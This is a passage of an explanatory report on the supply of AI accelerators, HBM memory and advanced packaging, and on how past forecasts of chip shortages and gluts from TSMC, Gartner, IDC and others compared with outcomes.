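# How forecasts of AI chip shortages have fared, and what drives the supply of advanced accelerators and memory

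## How an AI accelerator is made and what counts as a shortage

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium. Cloud companies and AI laboratories install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, where they train new models and run finished ones. Demand has exceeded supply for much of the time since 2023. Chipmakers, banks, market analysts and AI researchers have published many forecasts of when accelerators or their memory would run short, how long the shortage would last, and when a surplus would follow.

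Most of these forecasts depend on what happens in a few factories. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and Samsung as makers of its wafers. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing.

### From wafer to running server

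Production of the B200, an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, begins with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. TSMC prints many copies of the processor on the wafer, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. The B200 needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Each die is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) puts at 26 by 33 millimetres.

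Large dies are expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. About 60 dies of this size fit on a wafer, calculated from simple geometry. Epoch AI estimates the yield, the share of dies that work, at 40% to 70%, with 60% most likely. At 60%, one wafer supplies about 36 working dies, enough for 18 accelerators with two dies each.

Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. Each HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for a standard server memory module, so the processor can get data fast enough to keep computing. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM. Making HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as making ordinary DRAM.

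The connections between processor and memory are too dense for a circuit board. TSMC therefore sets the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. It calls this process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate; the general name is advanced packaging. A package that fails its test is costly because the working dies and memory in it are scrapped too. For the B200's version of the process, Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages pass. Nvidia wrote down stocks of low-yielding Blackwell material in the second quarter of its fiscal year 2025.

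Contractors then mount the packaged accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, along with ordinary processors, networking chips, cooling and power equipment. Nvidia acknowledges in its annual report that one missing part can hold up the sale of everything else. The finished rack also needs a data centre with electricity, and in the United States the developer of a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection.

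Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each of these steps is. The paper uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. HBM, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. The extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. TSMC also holds about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced processor wafers, and a single designer sells about 86% of AI accelerators.

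Because of this concentration, the people with the best information about future supply work for perhaps five companies, all of which have a commercial interest in the forecasts.

### Lead times

Once an accelerator's parts are in production, the waits are measured in weeks. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be on hand by the time packaging starts. Another Epoch AI dataset uses a 10-week lag for the dies, counted from when TSMC completes the wafer. Even these short lags matter when comparing a forecast with a calendar year, because with a 16-week lag, the accelerators that shipped in 2025 came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025.

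New factories take far longer. According to the industry site SemiWiki, C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach volume production. That makes three to five years in all. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, that construction of the company's second Arizona factory was complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027, at least fourteen months after the call.

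TSMC is getting more out of the buildings it already owns by converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one and moving work between factories. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected these measures to push the 3-nanometre lines past 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. They argued that cleanroom space, the dust-free floor needed to install machines, limits any further increase.

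Buyers cannot easily switch from TSMC to another chipmaker. Wei told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that adopting a chipmaking process takes about five years, from learning the technology through test chips to full production. Wei has an obvious interest in that being true, and some customers are trying to switch. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though Tesla is also having them made at TSMC.

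As a result, designers must commit money long before they know how much they can sell. Nvidia has faced lead times of more than twelve months and has responded by paying deposits and premiums and placing orders it cannot cancel. It also reports having had too few products at some times and too many at others.

### The smallest of three quantities

Because every accelerator needs processor dies, packaging and HBM in fixed proportions, a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Total output equals the smallest of three numbers, which follow from the formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

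- **Allowed by processor wafers:** wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator.
- **Allowed by packaging:** packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield.
- **Allowed by HBM:** gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per accelerator.

With the B200 figures above, 1,000 processor wafers supply 36,000 working dies, or 18,000 pairs. If 80% of packages pass their test, the result is 14,400 accelerators. Assembling the 18,000 packages uses about 3.5 million gigabytes of HBM, a fifth of which is scrapped. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas, so raising it from 80% to 90% would increase output by an eighth whichever input was short, a gain that counts of factory space don't capture.

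In mid-2023, packaging was the input in short supply. Patel and colleagues described how Nvidia ordered H100 processor wafers well before it needed them, and how TSMC stored them nearly finished until it had the capacity to package them. More processor wafers would not have increased that year's shipments.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 64% of the world's HBM by value in the last quarter of 2024. It puts their share of advanced processor wafers at about 7% over 2024 as a whole. Dividing the firms' output by their share of an input gives the most they could produce with the entire supply of that input. The table sets actual output at 100.

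| Input | Share used | Output it would allow | The same, with packaging doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers | 98% | 102 | 204 |
| HBM | 64% | 156 | 156 |
| Processor wafers | about 7% | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |

Packaging is the limit at 102. Doubling it does not double output, because HBM runs out at 156, and the gain is about half.

Even that estimate is generous, because much of the 36% of HBM that the four designers did not use went to other buyers. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI cites, estimated that Samsung alone shipped around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, shortly before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI values them at between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion, in a quarter when the whole HBM market came to about $7.5 billion. If $1.5 billion of HBM was unavailable to the four designers, the HBM ceiling falls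 from 156 to about 124, and doubling packaging would have allowed only about a fifth more accelerators.

The figure of 1,400 for processor wafers assumes that Apple, Qualcomm and every other buyer of advanced wafers would give up their share, which nobody expected. Still, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) makes a reasonable case that processor wafers were less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025 than packaging or HBM. Accelerator designers could outbid makers of phone chips for wafers, but they could not get much more packaging or HBM that way because AI was already taking most of both.

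The calculation also assumes a fixed mix of products. Nvidia's B300, the successor to the B200, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the same supply of memory is enough for a third fewer B300s than B200s. The actual sequence was close to the one in the table. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and by the fourth quarter the four designers were using 84% of CoWoS and 97% of HBM.

It is often hard to tell which limit applies at a given time, partly because suppliers plan around one another. Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that 3-nanometre wafers had become the main constraint and that packaging was easing; they pointed out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. Four months later, Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". Both statements may have been accurate when made. If TSMC sizes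 its packaging to match its wafer output, the two limits will be close, and a modest change in either can switch which one constrains supply.

### What counts as a shortage

A shortage is a period in which buyers cannot get the quantity they want at the price they expected to pay. In a glut, suppliers hold more than buyers want and prices fall. Both definitions depend on how much buyers want, which is harder to observe than how much factories make.

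Orders are an unreliable guide to demand. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that each customer gives TSMC a demand figure in good faith, but the figures add up to a total that TSMC considers too high. The company therefore makes its own estimate and checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. A forecast that simply adds up announced purchases will tend to predict a shortage.

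Unsold stock can look like the start of a glut even when supply is short. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, a year when memory for new ones was in extremely short supply. Nvidia probably meant them for Chinese customers and was waiting for permission to export them.

Scarcity can also affect price, quantity, or both, and Akimitsu's paper separates these effects. When an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. HBM made up about 60% of what the four designers spent on accelerator components in 2025 ($31.5 billion out of $52.1 billion), so a 10% rise in its price adds about 6% to the component bill. Gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, is a negligible part of a chip's cost. Its price could multiply without much effect on the cost of accelerators, but losing the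 supply altogether could stop production.

### How to judge a forecast

A forecast can be checked only if it has a forecaster, a date, a quantity and a deadline. TSMC's statement in April 2026 that its new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan would start volume production in the first half of 2027 has all four. Three months later an analyst asked Wei whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei replied that demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030 and that there might or might not be a dip before then. His answer may well prove right, but it is hard to think of an outcome that would show it to be wrong.

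Capacity, shipments, price and the duration of a shortage are different things, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. People most often confuse capacity with output. Analysts usually quote packaging capacity as a monthly rate at the end of the year. For the end of 2025, the estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. The midpoint would give 840,000 wafers over a full year. Actual output in 2025 was nearer 640,000, going by Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's consumption and its share of the total, because capacity grew throughout the year. Treating the year-end rate as the year's production would have overestimated supply by about 30%.

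A forecaster may correctly predict when the packaging shortage will end, but buyers may still have to wait for accelerators because HBM has become the limit. Whether the forecast was right depends on whether it was about packaging or accelerators, and many forecasts do not make this clear.

Forecasts cannot always be checked against a firm figure. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures treated as actual capacity are estimates from analysts and the trade press, which disagree. For the end of 2026, the estimates that Epoch AI uses run from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while *Masters of the Supply Chain*, by Creative Strategies, gives TSMC's target as 140,000. Figures for processor wafers are firmer, because TSMC reports revenue for each process and Epoch AI can divide that by an estimated price per wafer. Its results for 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 were between 4%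 and 13% above SemiAnalysis's count.

Epoch AI gives ranges for its estimates, and in *AI Chip Components* it advises trusting annual totals more than any single quarter. That advice also applies to the worked example above. Epoch AI's two published calculations for 2025 make different assumptions about lags and inventories, and they put the four designers' share of packaging at "over 90%" and about 87%. A forecast has not clearly missed if its error is smaller than the difference between such estimates. Several of the firms that supply the "actual" figures also publish forecasts, so checking forecasts against those figures is somewhat circular.

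A revised forecast is weaker evidence than an outcome. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on factories and equipment that year. In April it pointed to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion. The revisions are good evidence that TSMC's managers came to think they had planned too little, but much weaker evidence of how large demand will be, since the managers could be wrong again in either direction. Similarly, when an analyst moves the predicted end of a shortage from one year to the next, the analyst no longer stands by the earlier date, but only supply and prices in the earlier year can show whether it was wrong.

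## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the glut that followed

Car makers, PC makers and many other buyers ran short of chips between 2020 and 2022. The shortage had little to do with AI, but it is recent and has ended, so forecasts of when it would end can be checked against what happened. Losses in the glut that followed also changed how at least one maker of AI memory decides what to build.

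The market research firm Gartner (2021) traced the start of the shortage to power-management chips, display chips and microcontrollers, the small processors that run car windows, washing machines and similar devices. Contract chipmakers produce these on 200-millimetre wafers in older factories, where capacity was limited. The shortage then spread to testing, substrates (the bases on which chips are mounted) and other steps after wafer production. Suppliers of those steps sell commodity products and could not invest heavily at short notice. Prices rose throughout the supply chain, and by Gartner's count global chip revenue grew 26.3% in 2021.

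### Forecasts of the end

Five forecasts from 2021 and early 2022 are specific enough to check. The research firm Gartner made one in May 2021, and its competitor IDC published another that September in *Semiconductor market to grow by 17.3% in 2021 and reach potential overcapacity*. The news site Gizmodo collected the other three, which came from the chief executives of Intel and AMD.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
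|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Gartner | Normal supply by the second quarter of 2022; substrates possibly short until the fourth |
| 2021 | Pat Gelsinger, Intel | Shortage lasts "a couple of years", with some relief in 2023 |
| September 2021 | IDC | Balance by mid-2022, possible overcapacity in 2023 |
| September 2021 | Lisa Su, AMD | Less severe in the second half of 2022 |
| April 2022 | Pat Gelsinger, Intel | Shortage lasts into 2024 |

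Demand weakened within about three months of the last forecast. On 27 July 2022, Gartner (2022) announced that shortages were easing, business buyers' stocks were recovering quickly and lead times had begun to shorten. It cut its estimate of chip revenue growth for the year to 7.4%, from 13.6% in its April forecast.

PC shipments fell 16.2% in 2022, to 286.2 million, and the fourth quarter brought the largest fall since Gartner's records began in the mid-1990s (Gartner, 2023). Many households had bought a new computer during the pandemic and did not need another. Even so, IDC's *PC Shipments Continued to Slump During the Holiday Quarter* (2023) put the year's total well above the pre-pandemic level. Demand had only partly returned to normal, but the drop was enough to leave suppliers with excess stock.

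Graphics chips and memory went from shortage to glut sooner. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2022 was 44% lower than in the quarter before. Micron's DRAM prices fell by a low-teens percentage in the three months to early September and by more than 20% in the next three months. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said in the company's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) that the industry's imbalance between supply and demand was the most severe in 13 years.

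Gartner's date of mid-2022 was therefore about right for the market as a whole, as was Su's vaguer forecast. IDC came closest because it also warned of a surplus, although the surplus arrived some months before 2023. IDC expected new factories starting production towards the end of 2022 to cause it, but in memory, at least, the cause was slowing demand. By Micron's account, the industry's output in 2022 grew at close to its long-term rate, while growth in demand for DRAM dropped to a few per cent.

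Gelsinger's forecast did worst, and it moved in the wrong direction just as the market turned. He reasoned that chipmaking equipment had become scarce, so new factories would open late. ZDNet's *Intel CEO expects chip shortage to last until at least 2024* also reported that he was thinking chiefly of foundry capacity and equipment. He may have been right about the equipment market in April 2022, but a late factory prolongs a shortage only if buyers still want its output. By November 2023, IDC (2023) was describing contract chipmakers with idle capacity, and it expected chip revenue for that year to be 12.0% lower than in 2022. In July 2022, Gartner had correctly forecast a fall, but of only 2.5%.

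Some buyers still could not get enough chips after the general shortage had ended, so no single end date fits every buyer. Nvidia's data-centre revenue set a record in the same quarter that its gaming revenue fell sharply, and data-centre revenue would have been higher without supply disruptions. Car makers still lacked some kinds of chip in September 2022.

### Double ordering

Orders for chips fell much faster than people's use of them. Double ordering is one explanation. A supplier that cannot fill every order has to ration, so buyers who expect rationing order more than they need. Some place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one. The supplier can't tell padded orders from real ones, so it treats the total as demand and expands. Once supply recovers, buyers have plenty of chips, so they cancel the surplus orders and use their stock for a while.

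Suppose eleven buyers each need 10 chips a month, 110 in total, and the only supplier makes 100 and shares them out in proportion to orders. If everyone orders 10, everyone gets about 9.1. If one buyer orders 20, total orders rise to 120 and that buyer gets 16.7, while each of the others gets 8.3. The others soon do the same, which brings total orders to 220, more than twice the supplier's output, and everyone is back to 9.1 chips.

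The supplier is sceptical and expands only to 150 chips a month. The buyers still order 20 each but now receive 13.6, and together they put 40 chips a month into storage. After three months they hold 120 spare chips. They decide to use these up over the next four months, at 30 a month, so they order only 80 a month in total.

| Stage | Chips needed per month | Chips ordered | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
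| Shortage, honest orders | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Shortage, padded orders | 110 | 220 | 100 |
| Capacity expanded | 110 | 220 | 150 |
| Buyers use up their stock | 110 | 80 | 150 |
| Stock gone | 110 | 110 | 150 |

Orders fall by 64% although nobody's need for chips has changed. The supplier discounted its order book heavily, but over a quarter of its capacity still ends up idle. TSMC guards against this problem by making its own estimate of demand instead of adding up what its customers ask for.

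The fourth row resembles what Micron reported in September 2022. Customers in every market were cutting their stocks, which pushed demand for memory "well below end market consumption levels", according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022). This confirms that buyers had built up stock, but it is weaker evidence that they had padded their orders, because a buyer who sincerely overestimated its sales would have behaved the same way. Some car makers were instead cutting back on memory because they were waiting for the other chips that a car needs. Chipmakers do not publish how many of their orders turn out to be duplicates, so the share of the 2021 order book that was padding can only be guessed.

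### Nvidia's unsold chips

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, had expected supply to improve in the second half of 2022, but by August the company had more supply than it could sell. Nvidia (2022) announced quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, against the $8.1 billion it had forecast in May, and charges of about $1.32 billion, mostly for inventory. Kress blamed the uncertain economy and long-term purchase commitments that Nvidia had made in "a time of severe component shortages".

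The final charge was $1.34 billion, of which $1.22 billion was for inventory. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* divides the inventory charge into about $570 million for goods Nvidia already held and about $650 million for goods it had promised to buy and for penalties. More than half of the inventory charge came from commitments to suppliers. Nvidia's current deposits and non-cancellable orders for accelerator parts carry the same risk.

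For the full fiscal year, which ended in January 2023, Nvidia's inventory charges came to $2.17 billion, or 8% of revenue. Gross margin fell from 64.9% to 56.9%, so the charges account for nearly all of the fall. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* attributes them largely to excess stock of the Ampere generation, for which demand was lower than expected, particularly in China. Ampere included both gaming cards and the A100, then one of Nvidia's main AI accelerators. Months later, in mid-2023, Nvidia could not get enough packaging for the A100's successor, the H100.

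The evidence that Nvidia also cut its orders at TSMC is weaker. On 1 July 2022 TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA to Cut Down TSMC 5nm Orders* (2022) reported that Nvidia wanted fewer 5-nanometre wafers than it had booked before the cryptocurrency crash. Cryptocurrency miners, who had bought graphics cards in bulk, were selling them second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Apple, and Nvidia Reportedly Cutting Back on TSMC 5nm Orders*, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, added that TSMC refused to reduce production because Nvidia had paid in advance, but agreed to delay the first deliveries, possibly until early 2023. None of the companies would confirm the reports.

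In September a Taiwanese newspaper, citing JPMorgan, named Nvidia among four customers that had cut their TSMC orders. TSMC declined to comment on market rumours and said its capacity would stay tight for the rest of the year, according to EMSNow's *Taiwan's TSMC sees four big clients scale back orders*.

Nvidia's accounts don't settle the matter, because the commitments it paid for but could not use were mainly for Ampere products, while the wafers in the press reports were for the next generation of gaming cards. Later in the year, DigiTimes reported that all ten of TSMC's largest customers had adjusted their orders and that Nvidia was placing new orders for the A100 and H100. If that is right, Nvidia was delaying gaming chips and ordering more AI chips at the same time.

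### The memory makers' losses and cuts

Memory makers suffered more than Nvidia because both they and their customers held excess stock. Micron's inventory grew from 139 to 214 days' worth in one quarter. In its 2023 fiscal year, which ended in August, its revenue halved to $15.5 billion and it lost $5.8 billion (Micron, *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook*, 2023). SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won for 2023, about $5.8 billion (SK Hynix, *Reports first quarterly profit in a year*, 2024). Samsung's chip division lost a record 14.88 trillion won, about $11 billion (NECN).

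Micron and SK Hynix expected the glut to end sooner than it did. In September 2022 Micron forecast strong revenue growth in the second half of its 2023 fiscal year. Revenue for that half was $7.76 billion, slightly less than the $7.78 billion of the first half. Early in 2023 SK Hynix hoped for a rebound in the second half of the year, but it did not make a quarterly profit until the fourth quarter.

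Micron and SK Hynix responded by cutting investment. Micron spent $12.0 billion on factories and equipment in fiscal 2022. It first planned to spend $8 billion in 2023, then lowered the plan and spent $7.0 billion. Most of the reduction was in equipment, where it planned to cut spending by more than half. Micron also started about 20% fewer wafers, and by June 2023 it had announced that the cut would approach 30% (Micron, *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND*, 2023). SK Hynix planned to cut its investment by more than half from 19 trillion won in 2022 (Park, *SK hynix reaffirms 50% cut in investments after $1.4 billion loss*, 2023).

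Samsung, by contrast, began 2023 by ruling out an "artificial" cut in output and promising to invest about as much as the year before, because it considered a downturn a good time to prepare, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Semiconductor Escapes 'Deficit Crisis'*. Its chip division invested 48.4 trillion won in 2023 (Samsung, 2024) and 46.3 trillion won in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Memory Slump... Samsung Electronics Q4 Semiconductor Operating Profit*. Those totals include Samsung's contract chipmaking business, so they overstate what it spent on memory.

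### Did the cuts cause later shortages?

Conventional DRAM ran short again in 2025, and Micron's statements from around the time of the 2023 cuts partly support blaming those cuts. Mehrotra told investors in December 2022 that lower equipment spending would leave Micron's 2024 output materially below its earlier plans. The company also delayed its next DRAM manufacturing process until 2025 and expected its competitors to slow down in the same way.

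The cuts probably made the later shortage worse, but this is an inference, and the evidence does not establish that they were its main cause. Micron was describing its own plans for 2024, so its statements can't show how much DRAM the whole industry would have made in 2025 without the cuts. The timing fits, since chipmakers need years to turn investment into output. But Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, kept its investment high, and Micron more than doubled its planned spending on construction even as it bought fewer machines, because it wanted new buildings ready for the second half of the decade. The growth of HBM, which uses far more wafer capacity per bit, would have squeezed conventional memory anyway.

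Remarks by SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, are more direct evidence of an effect on managers. In January 2024, when the company announced that it had returned to profit in the previous quarter, Kim told analysts that the downturn had left it "no choice" but to approach investment differently, and that it would not cause another supply glut (Daum, *SK hynix swings to profit, remains cautious on facilities investment*). SK Hynix planned to keep any increase in its 2024 spending to a minimum, although its sales of HBM3, the memory used in the H100, had grown more than fivefold in 2023.

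## Advanced packaging: the 2023 forecast of an 18-month shortage

In the autumn of 2023 memory makers were still cutting output and contract chipmakers had idle lines, but TSMC could not package accelerators fast enough. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei that the shortage was of "our CoWoS capacity", not of AI chips (quoted in Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu thought its expansion should relieve the shortage in a year and a half. He spoke around the start of September, so the forecast fell due in about March 2025.

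TSMC had given a slightly earlier date in July. C. C. Wei, then chief executive, told analysts that the tightness would ease "probably towards the end of next year" (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023).

### Why packaging ran short

TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer and cuts the wafer up only after attaching the processors and memory, so it counts packaging capacity in wafers per month. The larger the interposer, the fewer accelerators fit on each wafer.

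Demand for CoWoS started small. In mid-2023 AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue, while phone chips, which did not need CoWoS, brought in a third. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a rush for accelerators. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all relied on CoWoS for theirs, so the new orders went to one small group of production lines. Liu said demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

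The slump in the rest of the industry left TSMC with spare capacity for making processor wafers. The company expected its 2023 revenue to fall by about 10%, and Wei told analysts that it had no trouble making the wafers for AI customers. Advanced packaging had no similar slack, because the customers who had cut their orders had not been using it.

To add packaging capacity, TSMC needs machines, materials and floor space. In July 2026 equipment makers had lead times of at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Buildings take longer. In 2023 TSMC announced a packaging plant costing nearly $2.9 billion, which was rumoured to open in 2027. A company can therefore expand a good deal within a year if it has empty floor space, but may wait three or four years if it has to build first.

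### Forecast and actual capacity

In August 2023, a month before Liu's interview, another forecaster expected the shortage to end even sooner. The firm, which Bajarin (2026) doesn't name in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, put the industry's CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month. It expected modest growth through 2025 and saw little chance that packaging would be a serious bottleneck after 2024.

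Epoch AI has since compiled year-end estimates of TSMC's capacity from SemiWiki and the market research firm TrendForce. The last column of the table divides the estimate by the forecast and shows the smallest and largest ratios the two ranges allow.

| Year | August 2023 forecast (wafers a month) | Estimated capacity at year-end | Estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 15,000 | 13,000–16,000 | 0.9–1.1 |
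| 2024 | 20,000–25,000 (second half) | 35,000–40,000 | 1.4–2.0 |
| 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 2.2–3.0 |

The forecaster had the starting point right but badly underestimated the growth. TSMC had passed the forecast for 2025 before the year began. The error is somewhat smaller if the forecaster meant an average for the year, not the rate in December. Epoch AI assumes capacity grew in a straight line between year-ends, which gives an average for 2025 of about 54,000 wafers a month, 1.8 to 2.2 times the forecast. However, the forecast covered the whole industry and the estimates cover only TSMC, so this comparison understates the error.

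Bajarin's own measure of the miss is larger, at 2.7 to 3.2 times, but it compares one forecast with another. The second forecast, from January 2025, was that TSMC would pass 80,000 wafers a month by the fourth quarter of that year. If Epoch AI's range is right, that forecast was at least 7% too high.

TSMC also beat its own plan. Wei told analysts in July 2023 that the company would add roughly "2x" of capacity, which literally means tripling it, but TSMC corrected the transcript to say that capacity would double in 2024. The midpoints of the estimates give growth of 2.6 times.

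### Did demand grow faster than supply?

Because capacity grew more than forecast, the shortage should have ended early. If it did not, demand must have exceeded the forecasts by an even wider margin, which can be estimated from Liu's figure of 80%.

If TSMC's capacity in late 2023 was 14,500 wafers a month, the midpoint of the range, and this met 80% of demand, then demand was about 18,000. On Epoch AI's straight-line estimate of capacity, TSMC passed 18,000 around the end of February 2024, a year before Liu's date, and reached about 45,600 by March 2025. For there to be a shortage in March 2025, demand would have had to grow to more than 2.5 times its late-2023 level in about 18 months.

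In July 2023 an analyst asked how TSMC could tell whether AI orders were real when customers were booking capacity so aggressively. Liu replied that the company could not extrapolate from the short-term "frenzy" or predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out the next year. For its planning, TSMC assumed that AI processors would make up a certain share of all data-centre processors and worked out demand from that. The 18-month forecast is best read as an estimate of how long TSMC would need to build enough capacity for the orders it could already see, and it overestimated that time.

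The analyst's worry was reasonable, given the double ordering suspected in the 2021 shortage. But if buyers had padded their CoWoS orders in 2023, they would probably have cancelled many of them once capacity grew. Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, and the four largest American accelerator designers were using nearly all of it in 2024 and most of it in 2025. TSMC's revenue is also evidence that the demand was real. In July 2023 the company expected AI processors to reach a low-teens percentage of its revenue within five years. In the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan recalled that the share had already been in the mid-teens in 2024, although TSMC may not have defined AI revenue the same way both times.

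Some of the extra demand came from bigger packages. Nvidia's H100 has one processor die and the B200 has two, so the same number of B200s needs more packaging wafers. Bajarin thinks forecasters missed how early accelerators would move to multi-die designs. Packages have kept growing. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC was producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure and developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

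Fewer packages fit on a wafer as they get larger. One exposure covers 858 square millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. By area alone, a wafer has room for 16 packages of five exposures, 9 of nine or 5 of fourteen. The real numbers are lower because rectangular packages leave unused space at the wafer's round edge. A forecaster who counted only accelerators would have greatly underestimated the number of packaging wafers needed.

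### TSMC's changing answers

In October 2025, seven months after the shortage was due to end under Liu's forecast, Wei told analysts that TSMC was "working very hard to narrow the gap" between supply and demand for CoWoS. Hariharan pointed out that TSMC had talked of doubling capacity and that even this seemed insufficient. Wei promised more capacity in 2026 but did not say how much or when the shortage would end.

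The emphasis then moved to processor wafers. In January 2026 an analyst asked whether electricity would hold back AI, and TSMC's managers answered that the company's own wafer supply was the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In April Wei expected supply to stay very tight and did not dispute Hariharan's reading that this included 2027. In July the problem was again packaging, which Wei said was limiting customers' growth. In October Wei said the wafer shortfall was still large and it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

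Liu's forecast was wrong, although packaging may have eased somewhat about nine months later than he predicted. By the last quarter of 2025, the four large designers' share of CoWoS capacity had fallen from 98% to 84% in a year, and HBM looked like the tighter limit. But other customers may have filled much of the remaining 16%, and Wei described both wafer and packaging capacity as very tight at the start of that quarter. The evidence fits a smaller shortage at the end of 2025 better than no shortage.

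### Who used the packaging in 2025

Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers.

To get these shares, Epoch AI first estimates how many accelerators each company sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. It adds the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because unsold chips and parts also use up supply. It then converts these totals into wafers, packaging and memory using each chip's specifications and assumed yields. It estimates the world's supply over an earlier window, to allow for production lags, at 3.2 to 3.5 million processor wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. Finally, it runs a simulation that repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and reports the median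 share.

Multiplied out, these figures mean the designers needed about 400,000 processor wafers and at least 520,000 packaging wafers. But TSMC and its competitors made more than five times as many processor wafers as packaging wafers.

The three shares differ in reliability. The conclusion would stand even if the 12% were off by half. The packaging share is more sensitive to error. If TSMC's true capacity were 10% higher than estimated, a share of 90% would fall to 82%. For the HBM share, Epoch AI divides by the value of the HBM market, which it takes from Micron's estimates, rather than by production capacity. Accelerators are the main use of HBM, so their makers would account for most HBM sales even in a glut. Only the packaging share measures how much slack was left.

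Epoch AI also acknowledges that it infers the number of chips instead of observing it, and that it guesses what each company holds in inventory. It leaves out the inventories of Google and Amazon, which probably makes their shares too low.

### Forecasts for 2026

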